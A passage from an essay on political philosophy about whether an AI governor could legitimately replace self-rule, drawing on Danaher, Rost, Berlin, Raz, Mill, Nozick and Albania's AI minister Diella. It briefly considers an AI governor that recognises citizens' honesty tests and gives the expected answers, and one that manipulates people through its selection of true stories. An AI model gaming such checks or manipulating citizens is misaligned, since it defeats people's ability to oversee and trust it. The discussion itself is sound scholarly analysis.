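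### Resisting algocracy or living with it

People might respond to this threat by dismantling the systems. The writer Evgeny Morozov urges them to treat the problem as political and to sabotage the system. Danaher doubts that people could dismantle the systems, because data-collecting devices are now part of almost everything they do and they have largely stopped noticing them.

He also doubts that they should. An understaffed tax office that gave up its software would collect less money for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that software might even be fairer, because it can protect minorities from the unconscious bias of human officials. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful designers might reduce them.

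The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way to keep people involved. European law already gives people a right to human review in some cases, but a reviewer can't properly review a decision that nobody can understand. If only specialists understand it, citizens and judges have to take the specialists' word.

Another idea is to make people cleverer with drugs or brain implants. Danaher proposed this in 2013 as a defence against rule by experts, but here he argues that raising everyone to the level of the cleverest humans would not help them understand a system that reasons unlike any human. Citizens could also turn cameras and sensors on the officials who watch them, but recordings of officials would not show why an algorithm made its decisions.

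Finally, everyone could have an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI. This idea was new when Danaher wrote, but is now easy to carry out. He objects that people would have to trust whoever built the assistant. He also points out that in human-computer chess teams, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. If people do best by deferring to their assistants, they will understand no more than before. He also considers merging human minds with machines, but finds it too speculative to rely on.

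Danaher thinks the most promising response is to combine a right to review with enhancement, though he is not very hopeful about it. He says people may have to accept some loss of understanding to get the systems' benefits, and he asks them to be sure they can live with that. He does not conclude that they must give up the systems no matter what they would lose. He therefore treats opacity as a serious drawback to be weighed against the benefits, and saving 20,000 lives a year would presumably count heavily in the systems' favor.

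### Whether an algorithm owes anyone an explanation

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. Opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or breach their obligations to the public. But algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force.

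A minister who closes a maternity ward and refuses to say why wrongs the residents, because she has a duty to account for how she uses her office. A river that floods the ward also gives no reasons, but it has no such duty and wrongs nobody. If an AI governor is more like the river, its failure to explain a decision may infuriate people without breaching any duty.

Volkov does not conclude that rule by algorithm is legitimate. He thinks its critics need other grounds for calling it illegitimate, and some are easy to find. Unlike a river, an algorithm that governs relies on people to enforce its decisions. An officer who evicts a family on the governor's orders without being able to tell them why may breach a duty of her own. So may the politicians who set up a system that they knew would never provide reasons for its decisions.

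An algorithm without duties also seems unlikely to have a right to rule. If it can't owe citizens anything, it is hard to see how they could owe it obedience, although they might owe it to one another to follow its rules.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, suggests that a system that only applies rules people have written may be their tool. A system very likely has power itself if it can affect others substantially, could have acted otherwise and is under nobody's effective control. The people who control a tool can owe an explanation for what it does. Whether a system with its own power also has duties depends on whether it is a moral agent, which Lazar treats as a separate matter. Volkov's objection therefore applies to a governor that has power but no moral capacities, which is how most people would picture an optimiser.

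### Rulers and ruled with comparable minds

Rost thinks the difficulty lies in an unstated assumption among theorists of government that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable powers of understanding. Nobody had reason to question this while every ruler was human. Rawls assumed that citizens could follow a justification if offered one, Pettit that they could tell when a government was treating them arbitrarily, and Raz that they could judge its record.

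To see what happens without the assumption, Rost applies six tests to an imagined AI that is far more capable than any human and has a limited mandate within a democratic system.

| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends largely on technical progress |
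| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can citizens effectively contest its power? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

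Independent courts could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, which would help with subsidiarity. Several AI systems that checked one another would make government more resilient than a single system would. Rost does not think new institutions would be enough for legitimacy and non-domination, because nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the justification, or to contest a ruler who outperforms them at everything.

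Rost also argues that the failures would occur together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and appoint somebody else. If they could not judge an AI's work at all, they would learn nothing from its explanations, gain nothing by questioning it, and not know when to penalise it.

One objection is that the result is circular, because a ruler defined as exceeding everyone's understanding was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that a failure may reveal a limit of the theory instead of a fault in the AI. The mixed results show that not everything fails the tests, but they don't show that this AI could have passed. And if the fault may lie in the theory, failing the tests is not yet a reason to refuse the AI's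 rule.

The governor in the test case is also easier to judge than Rost's AI, at least on its overall record, but residents could not tell from that record whether it was right to close the ward.

### True explanations and persuasive ones

An AI that explained itself well might seem to solve the problem. People could question it about any decision at any time, and it could adapt its answers to each person's background. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) argues that a community must be sufficiently informed about a decision to authorise it. On this view, an AI could help devise policies as long as people could understand and then approve them, perhaps by a vote.

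But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of her race may say that her income is too low, and his figures may be correct. The governor in the test case does not lie, but it might simplify. If its reasoning about the ward has thousands of steps, any explanation short enough to read will leave most of them out. Residents would not know whether it had left out something that mattered to them.

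Residents want to know whether the governor treats other towns in the same way and what it will close next, and for that they need its real grounds. Perhaps this asks too much, since people generally accept a judge's written judgment if the reasons support the verdict, without checking whether they are her real reasons. A sound justification does show that a decision was acceptable, but it doesn't answer the residents' other questions.

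Citizens can test an explanation by what it predicts. If the governor closed the ward because it had too few births, it should also close other wards that have as few births and are as close to another hospital. If asked what it would do if births doubled, it should give a different answer. Citizens could put hundreds of such questions to it and look for exceptions. A rival AI could help them, though they would then have to decide which AI to believe. Researchers can also look inside the system, but according to Rost, current methods pick out individual features of a model without explaining its decisions.

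These tests work less well on a governor that recognises them and can give the expected answers. The test case avoids this problem by assuming the governor is honest. Real citizens would first have to establish its honesty, partly with the same tests. If they succeeded, the governor could meet much of Danaher's demand for understanding, though it still would not have to let anyone take part.

### Judges who could have stood in the dock

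Even people who fully understand a decision may want someone to hold responsible for it. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that judges should be people who could have been defendants themselves. Sparks and Jayaram trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought of democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn. Lawmakers who have to obey their own laws have a selfish reason to make them bearable.

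Brennan-Marquez and Henderson care less about this incentive than about what a sentence means. If the judge could have been the defendant, both can see the sentence as a limit that a community of equals has set on all its members and that happens to fall on the defendant in this case. An AI could never have been the defendant, so it cannot judge the defendant as an equal.

Existing courts often fall short of this standard too. A judge might face a charge of drunk driving, but a judge born in the country will probably never seek asylum there, and a rich one is unlikely to stand trial for stealing food. Juries do better, but most official decisions do not involve a jury. Sparks and Jayaram also imagine a society that picks its rulers at random when they are young and lets them rule for life. Anyone could have been a ruler, yet the rulers' decisions would hardly be democratic. Brennan-Marquez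 and Henderson can answer that role-reversal is a matter of degree and that an AI offers none at all. But if a small degree is enough to make a human judge acceptable, it is unclear why role-reversal should matter so much.

Sparks and Jayaram suggest an amended version, in which we must be able to blame those who judge us. A defendant can resent a judge's harshness, and the judge can feel the reproach. In a caste system, by contrast, the upper castes judge the lower ones, who may not reproach them in return. People can criticise an automated system, but resenting it makes little sense. They could blame its designers, but the designers may truthfully say they did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure whether a democratic community needs blame or could manage with criticism alone.

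Human courts pass this test more easily, though not always. A judge with a secure post may not care what a burglar thinks of her, and she may punish him for saying it in court. If parliament has fixed the sentence, blaming her for it would be as unfair as blaming a clerk who has no discretion. The burglar would have to blame legislators who have never met him, but who chose the sentence and can be ashamed of that choice.

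An AI with something like a will might also meet the requirement of blame. Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that people could properly blame such an AI. Blame would achieve little if the AI was indifferent to it, but an AI that took blame seriously and changed its conduct would respond better than some judges do. The requirement of blame therefore does not rule out every AI governor, whereas Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement does, because even an AI with a will could not have been born in the defendant's place.

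Worries about blame and worries about domination apply to different kinds of AI governor. A governor that only applies published rules has no will, so it cannot dominate people, but they cannot blame it either. People can blame a governor that has a will, but it can also dominate them. An optimiser may raise both worries, because it is an agent by Pettit's definition but may lack the kind of will that people can sensibly resent. Citizens could put a human in charge of a rule-based governor and blame her instead, but this would be fair only if she had real control over it.

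### Who answers for Diella

Albania has tried something like this with Diella, its AI minister for public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama unveiled the system on 11 September 2025 as an avatar of a woman in traditional costume (EU Institute for Security Studies [EUISS], 2025). He promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption" because nobody could bribe or intimidate Diella (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Firstpost reported that ministries would hand over the awarding of tenders step by step, and that the government had not disclosed how closely humans would oversee the system. Rama's later procurement model left the decisions to humans, at least formally.

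A week after the announcement, Rama had Diella address parliament. "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function," the avatar told lawmakers, according to DW. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes, with little chance to question the new minister. The opposition boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a parliament of 140, Fortune (2025) reported.

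DW reports that Rama himself holds direct responsibility for Diella, but the Lowy Institute describes a worry that political avatars could become scapegoats, and quotes an observer's joke that governments will "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. So far, prosecutors have blamed people, in a bid-rigging case that concerns officials at the state agency that built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

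39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the president's decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or existing law. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, according to *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026).

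The decrees remain in force, but the court's reasoning leaves Diella with much less authority than its title suggests. The court said that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability. It found that the provisions had no independent constitutional effect for it to review, and that the case did not concern any specific constitutional office-holder. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, on the court's reasoning, the decrees did not create a new ministry. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama had already described Diella more modestly at the UN General Assembly in September, calling it an AI instrument.

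People still have to answer legally for whatever Diella does, but they may not know enough to do so. Suppose a builder loses a contract because the software gave his bid a low score. The official who signed the contract can say she relied on the score. The developers can say they did not foresee a bid like his, and the prime minister has presumably never seen the bid. The court has ruled out blaming Diella, but it did not decide which of these people is responsible. It also found that the members of parliament had no standing to bring their case, so a losing bidder may have to bring his own to find out.

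## Why it matters that people govern themselves

Even if an AI governor explained every decision truthfully and somebody answered for every mistake, the citizens would still decide nothing together. Whether they would lose anything depends on what is good about self-rule. This is easy to confuse with the good of living as one likes, which an AI governor might let people do more.

### The liberal-minded despot

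In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) distinguished two questions. "How far does government interfere with me?" is about negative liberty, the area in which a person can act without others stopping him. "Who governs me?" is about positive liberty, the wish to be one's own master. A liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a lot of personal freedom, while a democracy might take much of it away. Berlin allowed that self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better than other systems do, but he saw no necessary connection between self-government and individual liberty.

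The AI governor might be a despot of this kind. Suppose elected parliaments had banned Sunday trading, made divorce slow and expensive, and required a licence to cut hair. The governor repeals all three laws, and with 30% more income people can also afford to retrain or move house. Their personal autonomy grows even though they have lost self-rule. A defender of the governor can cite the repeals to rebut a citizen who complains that it will run her private life, but not one who wanted the country to repeal the laws itself.

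In a later passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin called self-rule "a fundamental human need, something valuable in itself". But he worried about how rulers misuse the idea of being one's own master. They claim that people have a "real" self that wants whatever the ruler orders, so people who obey are really pleasing themselves. Berlin thought a ruler might sometimes be right to coerce a man for his own good, but wrong to claim that the man had therefore chosen it. The same objection applies to the suggestion that citizens govern themselves through the AI because it does what they would do if they were wiser. Even if it does, they haven't made the decisions themselves.

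### What an autonomous life needs

Joseph Raz, whose account of authority rests on how well rulers serve the ruled, also wrote an influential account of personal autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He says an autonomous person is part author of his own life. Burra (2016) sets out the conditions for this in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*.

One is having the mental abilities to reason, to plan and to be somewhat aware of oneself. Another is an adequate range of options. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can make only trivial choices, and a woman who can think of nothing but how to stay alive because a wild animal is hunting her. Neither is autonomous. The remaining condition is independence from coercion and manipulation, which both subject one person's will to another's. (Raz also uses "independence" for his rule that some decisions lie outside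 any authority's reach, which is a separate matter.)

AI rule would probably give most people more options by making them richer and healthier, but it would remove a few. Raz points out that some options exist only because a society has the right institutions. Under a governor with general powers, nobody could spend their life as a member of parliament. Few people want to, but Raz also says that a person's options must let them exercise all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise. If arguing about how to live together is one of these capacities, people would lose a whole kind of activity and not just a career. It is hard to be confident about this, because many people avoid politics and seem no worse off.

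An excellent governor would also be good at spotting options that are bad for people, and might remove them. Raz would see little harm in that, because he thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that this claim is too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need some immoral options to have an adequate range of choice. If so, a governor that removed every bad option could threaten personal autonomy even though each removal did some good.

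The governor's laws coerce people by threatening penalties, but parliament's laws did too. On Burra's reading, Raz thinks coercion wrongs people partly by insulting them, since it treats them as unable to run their own lives. He adds that an ideal liberal state committed to protecting autonomy would not insult people this way. An AI governor with the same commitment presumably wouldn't either. But what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, and Raz notes that the right to vote may mean more in one country than in another. People whose grandparents were imprisoned for demanding the vote might reasonably take its loss harder.

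Manipulation seems a greater danger because it can leave every option open. A governor that knew its citizens well enough could stop them smoking without ever lying, by choosing which true stories reached them.

Even so, a person can meet all of Raz's conditions without taking any part in government. Many people who live abroad for decades meet them, though they can't vote where they live. If self-rule matters, it must matter for some other reason.

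### What people become under a good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argues against the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the despot would make good laws, appoint honest officials and keep taxes light. He considers this a huge concession, because such a ruler would have to be "all-seeing" and follow every branch of government in every district within a twenty-four-hour day. An AI governor might manage this, but Mill's objection would still apply because it concerns the effect on the people being governed.

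Mill thinks people under a good despot would become passive. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a subject when their thinking will have no effect, so people would understand public affairs about as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. Their sympathies would shrink too, because people stop caring about a country when they have nothing to do for it. They would turn to making money and amusing themselves. Mill even thinks that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

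Mill considers a despot who tries to avoid this by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. People would then form their own opinions, and eventually most would oppose something he wanted. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king and no longer a despot. If he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or enter a conflict that Mill expected him to lose. The AI governor would face the same choice, although it might not lose the conflict. If it always gave way to a settled majority, the people would still be ruling.

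This is a prediction about people's character, so it is an objection about results, though not about deaths or incomes. Mill's evidence for it is weak, mostly Rome and some contemptuous remarks about "Oriental" peoples. Democracies also contain millions of citizens who know little about politics, perhaps because one vote gives them little reason to learn. Mill himself put more faith in jury service and local office than in voting, because they make ordinary people decide things that affect others. An AI that handled only flood defence and interest rates would not affect either. His argument is much more worrying if an AI has held general powers for two or three generations, when no living person would have any experience of governing.

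Mill made an exception for a temporary dictator who uses his power to remove the obstacles to a people's freedom. In *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, Chiu and Taylor explain his occasional support for undemocratic rule in a similar way, saying that an enlightened despot should cultivate the virtues that democracy requires. An AI that governed a ruined country for ten years while training its successors might qualify for this exception, but the governor in the test case does not, because it took over from a people who already governed themselves.

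### What a people can achieve

Many objections to epistocracy are about which people would get power. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed* discusses the complaint that advantaged groups would have more representation than disadvantaged ones. This is no problem if an AI rules and nobody votes. The objection that Donahue thinks still applies to an AI runs roughly as follows:

1. A people should have an adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement, over and above what its members achieve as individuals.
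2. No form of epistocracy gives a people this opportunity.
3. So every form of epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, however good the ruler is at finding correct decisions.

He might have in mind an achievement like Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire. Parliament passed the law in 1833, after decades of campaigning in which hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions. If an AI governor had abolished slavery a century earlier, the British would have had no part in it.

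One might doubt the second premise, because people can do much good together without governing. In Britain, a charity runs most of the lifeboats, with mainly volunteer crews. Under an AI governor, citizens could still staff lifeboats, visit prisoners and take in refugees. Donahue could answer that these are the achievements of groups within a people, whereas a law commits everyone. But if a law passed by 52 votes to 48 counts as the achievement of the whole people, including those who opposed it, it would be odd to deny that a voluntary movement joined by most of the population also counts.

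Voting for the governor might also be a moral achievement, since a people who gave up power to save 20,000 lives a year would have done something admirable. But they could do it only once, and their grandchildren would have had no part in it. Wall draws a similar distinction for individuals, between living autonomously and having once autonomously chosen a life without freedom. A people who voted for a governor they can never remove have chosen their situation but no longer govern themselves.

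The first premise is harder to defend. An earlier abolition of slavery would have denied the British an achievement, but no decent person would have asked the slaves to wait so that the British could have it. A mountain rescue team that sent a helicopter away so that its members could carry the climber down themselves would deserve contempt. A rescue is admirable partly because the rescuers care more about the climber than about having rescued him. So a people cannot decently refuse the governor just to have moral achievements, at least where the governor would save lives.

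Donahue could say that he is concerned with everything a people might ever do, not just one rescue. A rescue team that never went out again would lose its whole purpose and might reasonably grieve over that, but the climbers would still want the helicopter.

### Self-respect

Donahue's argument is about what citizens do, but AI rule could also affect their sense of their own standing. Berlin noticed that people may prefer being "bullied and misgoverned" by members of their own group to being treated well by a remote superior. He had in mind former colonies, where some people complained less about rude officials of their own nation than they had about gentle administrators from abroad. He thought paternalism insulted people because it failed to recognise them as human beings with purposes of their own. But he also said that they wanted recognition, and that calling it liberty was confusing.

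It is unclear how far the objection to colonial rule applies to a machine. Colonial administrators came from a nation that considered itself superior, and they treated the people they governed as not quite grown up. An AI governor would belong to no nation or class and would exclude everyone from power alike, so citizens could still recognise one another as equals.

*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that people can give or withhold authority only within a community of relative equals. Even without rivalry between groups, if everyone regarded an AI's judgement as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to resist it, and people would defer to it blindly. This would undermine what John Rawls called the social basis of self-respect, which includes seeing oneself as a "self-originating source of valid claims". When a citizen says that her village needs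 a bus, her claim counts for something because she makes it, whether or not she can prove that the bus is a good use of money. Under AI rule, her claim might count only as evidence of what the village needs.

A considerate governor could give weight to people's wishes simply because they are theirs. Citizens would then be like hotel guests, whose wishes matter a great deal but who have no say in running the hotel. Guests don't usually lose their self-respect, but they stay only a short time. Most people also draw their self-respect mainly from work, family and friends rather than politics. The argument from self-respect is therefore strongest where citizens come to believe that their opinions on public matters are worthless. A good governor would try to prevent any misery this belief caused. The deeper complaint is that citizens would be right to think that nothing depended on their opinions.

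### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick used a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to test whether it matters that people do things for themselves, even when the results would be as good without them. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. One reason he gave is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

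If Nozick is right, there is more to a good life than how it feels from the inside. But this has little bearing on the AI governor, which doesn't deceive anyone. Its citizens really do live longer and earn more. Nozick briefly mentions another device that is much closer to the AI governor, a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He thought the most disturbing thing about such machines was that they would live our lives for us.

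People's reactions to a result machine surely depend on the task. A father who wants to bring up his daughter would not hand her over to a machine that could do it equally well, though he would happily let one wash the dishes. So doing a thing oneself can matter apart from the results, but we can't tell from Nozick's examples whether governing a country is more like raising a child or washing dishes. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the philosopher John Tasioulas counts governing among the activities whose process matters. He argues that democracy affirms each citizen's dignity by letting them take part as free and equal members. This argument may not persuade people who see taking part as a chore.

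Some also suspect that people reject the machine only because they prefer what they are used to. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along. When they knew little about the life outside, just under half chose to stay. This result is hard to explain if the students cared only about reality, since almost all of them should then have left, or only about pleasant experience, since they would then have had little reason to leave.

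Suppose the test case were reversed, so that people had always lived under the AI governor and were offered self-rule, which would bring 20,000 early deaths a year and a large cut in income. Many would probably refuse. Their refusal would weaken the claim that everybody sees the value of self-rule but not refute it, because they might be attached to what they knew. Familiarity could explain either preference, so neither is good evidence of what self-rule is worth.

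### One vote in ten million

A sceptic might say that the citizens would lose almost nothing by giving up their votes. Suppose all 10 million of them vote on a law, and between 4.5 and 5.5 million will support it, with every total in that range equally likely. One person's vote then has roughly a one in a million chance of changing the result. Some defenders of voting answer that even a tiny chance of doing a lot of good is worth having. That may be a sound reason to vote in an ordinary election, but it justifies voting by its results, and the governor produces better results than voters do.

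Nozick's tale of the slave makes the same challenge more vivid. You begin as the slave of a brutal master. He becomes kinder and punishes only breaches of stated rules. Later he lets his 10,000 slaves work for wages in the city, provided that they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. Then he lets all of them except you vote on how much of your earnings to take and what you may not do. They allow you to join their discussions. Later they let you fill in a ballot too, which they will look at only if they tie, and they have never tied. Finally they count your ballot with the others, but it changes the result only if there would otherwise be a tie. Nozick asks which of these changes made it no longer the tale of a slave.

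A single vote gives a citizen almost no control over her government, so she seems to lose almost none if she loses that vote to an AI governor. If the governor also took less of her pay and forbade fewer things than her fellow voters did, she might call herself freer.

The story is powerful partly because the others vote on how you may spend your own time and money. Having a vote does little to protect you from a majority that wants to control your private life. As Berlin's example of the despot already suggested, personal autonomy needs its own defences, such as constitutional rights. But a vote on a public matter, such as the height of a flood barrier, can still be worth having.

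If the master in the story hands the decisions over to the 10,000 and can't take them back, they no longer have a master. Together they have full control, even though each of them has very little. The AI governor would take away this joint control, and adding up 10 million tiny individual losses does not measure that loss. The sceptic can fairly ask why the group's control should matter to a member who hardly affects what the group does.

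### Making something together

Taking part in something can be valuable even if one's own part makes no difference to how it turns out. If a woman who sings in a choir of two hundred stayed at home, nobody in the audience would notice. But when she takes part, she has sung the piece herself, and she would not accept a recording as a substitute.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman reaches a similar account of democracy after ruling out others. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI that has studied everything people have ever digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. If democracy is valuable only for its results, then people would be morally obliged to hand power to a safe and superior algocrat. A defence of democracy based on social equality, like Kolodny's concern about inferiority, does not clearly count against an algocrat either. The remaining defence is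 that people in a democracy can see their social world as their own making. Under an AI's rule, they might feel alienated from that world even if it reliably served their interests. Lechterman says it is unclear how much this loss matters, and that many people may accept it in return for a large reduction in injustice.

One objection to this idea is that singers choose to join a choir, while citizens mostly don't choose their country and often hate its laws. The factory owner who voted against a limit on river pollution may not see that limit as his own. He can still say that he had a chance to persuade the others, that his vote counted as much as anyone's, and that he may win next time. Members of a club who lose a vote often say "we decided" anyway. But he can't honestly say that if he belongs to a minority that loses every time. Authorship of this kind comes in degrees, and some existing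 democracies offer little of it.

Revel and Pénigaud find more self-government in citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen largely by lot study an issue and recommend what to do. Members may meet over many weekends for up to nine months. They form bonds, come to see themselves as a group, and claim authorship of their proposals both individually and collectively. An AI that summarised the same people's opinions would not turn them into a group. But very few citizens sit in such an assembly, so the others would need a further reason to regard its work as theirs.

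Perhaps an AI could govern on the people's behalf by working out what they want. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a bot, trained on that person's views, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), the computer Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country.

Revel and Pénigaud reject the assumption behind such schemes that the people's will already exists and only needs to be measured accurately. People change their minds as they argue and learn what others will accept, and different procedures produce different results. If so, Multivac cannot discover what the people would have decided, because there is no such fact until they decide. Elections do not measure an existing will either, but citizens can at least see how elections work and know that each vote counts equally.

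### Whether political questions have answers to find

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2024) thinks that both the fears and the hopes of rule by AI are exaggerated. He argues that the main obstacle is that AI *cannot* take over politics, rather than that it *should not*. People and machines make decisions very differently, and he believes that human beings are at their best in the strictly political part of politics. More data and computing power would not change this.

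As a forecast of what machines will be able to do, this is risky, and the test case assumes that it is wrong about deaths and incomes. A stronger version of the argument draws on Berlin, who wrote that where people agree about ends, only questions of means remain, and that these are technical questions that "experts or machines" could settle. Political questions arise because people disagree about ends. As with Dahl's trade-offs, the governor can't be an expert in these questions if they have no correct answers.

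This would considerably reduce what the governor can offer. It may be far better than any parliament at predicting what will happen to a village if the bypass goes ahead. But if reasonable people would still disagree after seeing its prediction, letting it decide would not make the decision more accurate, and they would lose the chance to settle the matter among themselves. They might still want it to decide because it was quicker or more impartial, but tossing a coin would also be quick and impartial.

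Adelstein hopes that an AI could find correct answers to such questions. Even if it could not, some answers are clearly worse than others. A country that kept slavery because its citizens disagreed about ends would not be making a reasonable choice among equally good answers.

Ends and means are also hard to separate in practice. The right height for a flood barrier depends on how much people should spend to prevent one death, as well as on engineering. Parliament could choose that figure and leave the governor to design the barriers. The citizens would then have decided something important for themselves, but some of them would drown if they set the figure too low.

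## What makes a value non-negotiable

A parliament that decides how much to spend on preventing one death puts a price on lives, at least for that purpose. Many people think some values should never have a price, and they call them non-negotiable. The word covers several claims, and which one a person means affects whether saving 20,000 lives a year could ever justify giving up self-rule.

### A very large weight

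Someone who calls a value non-negotiable may mean only that it matters enormously. An optimiser can easily account for this by giving the value a large weight. Let S be a country's degree of self-rule, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and let L be the number of lives saved. The optimiser can then score each option as W × S + L, where the weight W is the number of lives that complete self-rule is worth.

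If an optimiser values a country's full self-rule as much as 10 million lives, it will refuse to give up all self-rule to save 9 million people, but will give it up to save 11 million. It will also make smaller exchanges, such as giving up a thousandth of the country's self-rule to save slightly more than 10,000 people. People who say that no number of lives would justify giving up self-rule must therefore mean something stronger than giving it a very large weight.

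### Lexical priority

One value has lexical priority over another if people rank options by the first value and use the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only when the earlier ones match. If self-rule has lexical priority over lives, the number of lives matters only when the options have equal self-rule, so no number of lives can make up for even a slight loss of self-rule.

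The best-known example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which gives basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, priority over economic gains. A society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. A debating chamber can make members speak in turn so that they can be heard, but a government may not silence its critics to speed up growth. Any inequality in liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it.

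Rawls gives the basic liberties priority only once a society is well enough off for people to exercise them effectively. A poorer society may restrict them if that is necessary to reach this stage. He later added that meeting basic needs might come before the liberties. His list of basic liberties is also short, and leaves out the right to own factories.

Rawls saw that a lexical ranking becomes absurd if people can always have more of the value at the top. A government that put fair elections first, for example, could always make them slightly fairer by hiring another thousand observers, so it would never build a hospital. He therefore wanted the higher principles to have definite requirements that a society could meet before moving on to the lower ones. Even then, he thought a lexical ranking was only an approximation that worked in special conditions.

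### Why a single score cannot express it

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single real-valued score can reproduce a lexical ranking of continuous quantities, with better options always scoring higher.

1. Take any level of self-rule between 0 and 1. At that level, saving one life is better than saving nobody, so it scores higher. There is a gap between the two scores, and every gap between two numbers contains a fraction. Pick one.
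2. Now take a slightly higher level of self-rule. Saving nobody at the higher level beats saving one life at the lower level, because self-rule comes first. The gap for the higher level therefore lies entirely above the gap for the lower one, and the two fractions must be different.
3. So every level of self-rule has a fraction of its own. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions. The score therefore cannot exist.

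An optimiser can still follow a lexical ranking by comparing options on self-rule first and on lives only if there is a tie. But it can't add everything up and compare totals the way it did with the flood barrier and the cancer screening.

The proof also requires self-rule to vary continuously. Suppose a country of 10 million people either has self-rule (S = 1) or doesn't (S = 0), and L is the number of those people a policy saves. A score of 10,000,001 × S + L then always puts self-rule first, but only because the weight on self-rule is larger than the number of lives any policy could save. The score stops behaving like lexical priority when results are uncertain. If a policy would save 11 people but had a one-in-a-million chance of ending self-rule, that risk would lower the expected score by only about 10, the equivalent of 10 lives, so the optimiser would choose the policy.

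### Side constraints

Weights and lexical rankings both determine what people should aim for. The side constraints Nozick describes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* instead limit what someone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing violations of the same constraint. An optimiser with a side constraint rules out every forbidden action and then chooses the highest-scoring action that is left.

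Nozick contrasts side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total amount of rights violations. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless the police chief frames an innocent man for the crime that enraged it and hangs him. Hanging the man would violate one person's rights instead of five people's, so a chief who wants to minimise violations should hang him. Giving rights lexical priority would not help the man, because the five have rights too. But if the chief treats the right not to be killed as a side constraint, he may not hang the man, even though the mob will then kill five people.

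It seems odd to care about a right and yet refuse to violate it once to prevent five violations. Nozick answers that people are separate. When someone gives up an hour of pleasure now to avoid a day of pain later, the same person gains and loses. The hanged man gets nothing back, and there is no larger being who benefits from his loss. But each of the five also has only one life. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that it is hard to explain why we may not minimise the thing we object to. If a killing is wrong only because of what the victim loses, five killings are worse than one. Side constraints make more sense if morality is partly about how one person may treat another, and not only about how much people lose.

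A side constraint demands less than lexical priority in another respect. A government that treats self-rule as a side constraint must not abolish it, but can build a hospital instead of spending more money to strengthen self-rule.

### The hijacked aircraft

A German law of January 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use to kill people, if nothing else would stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void.

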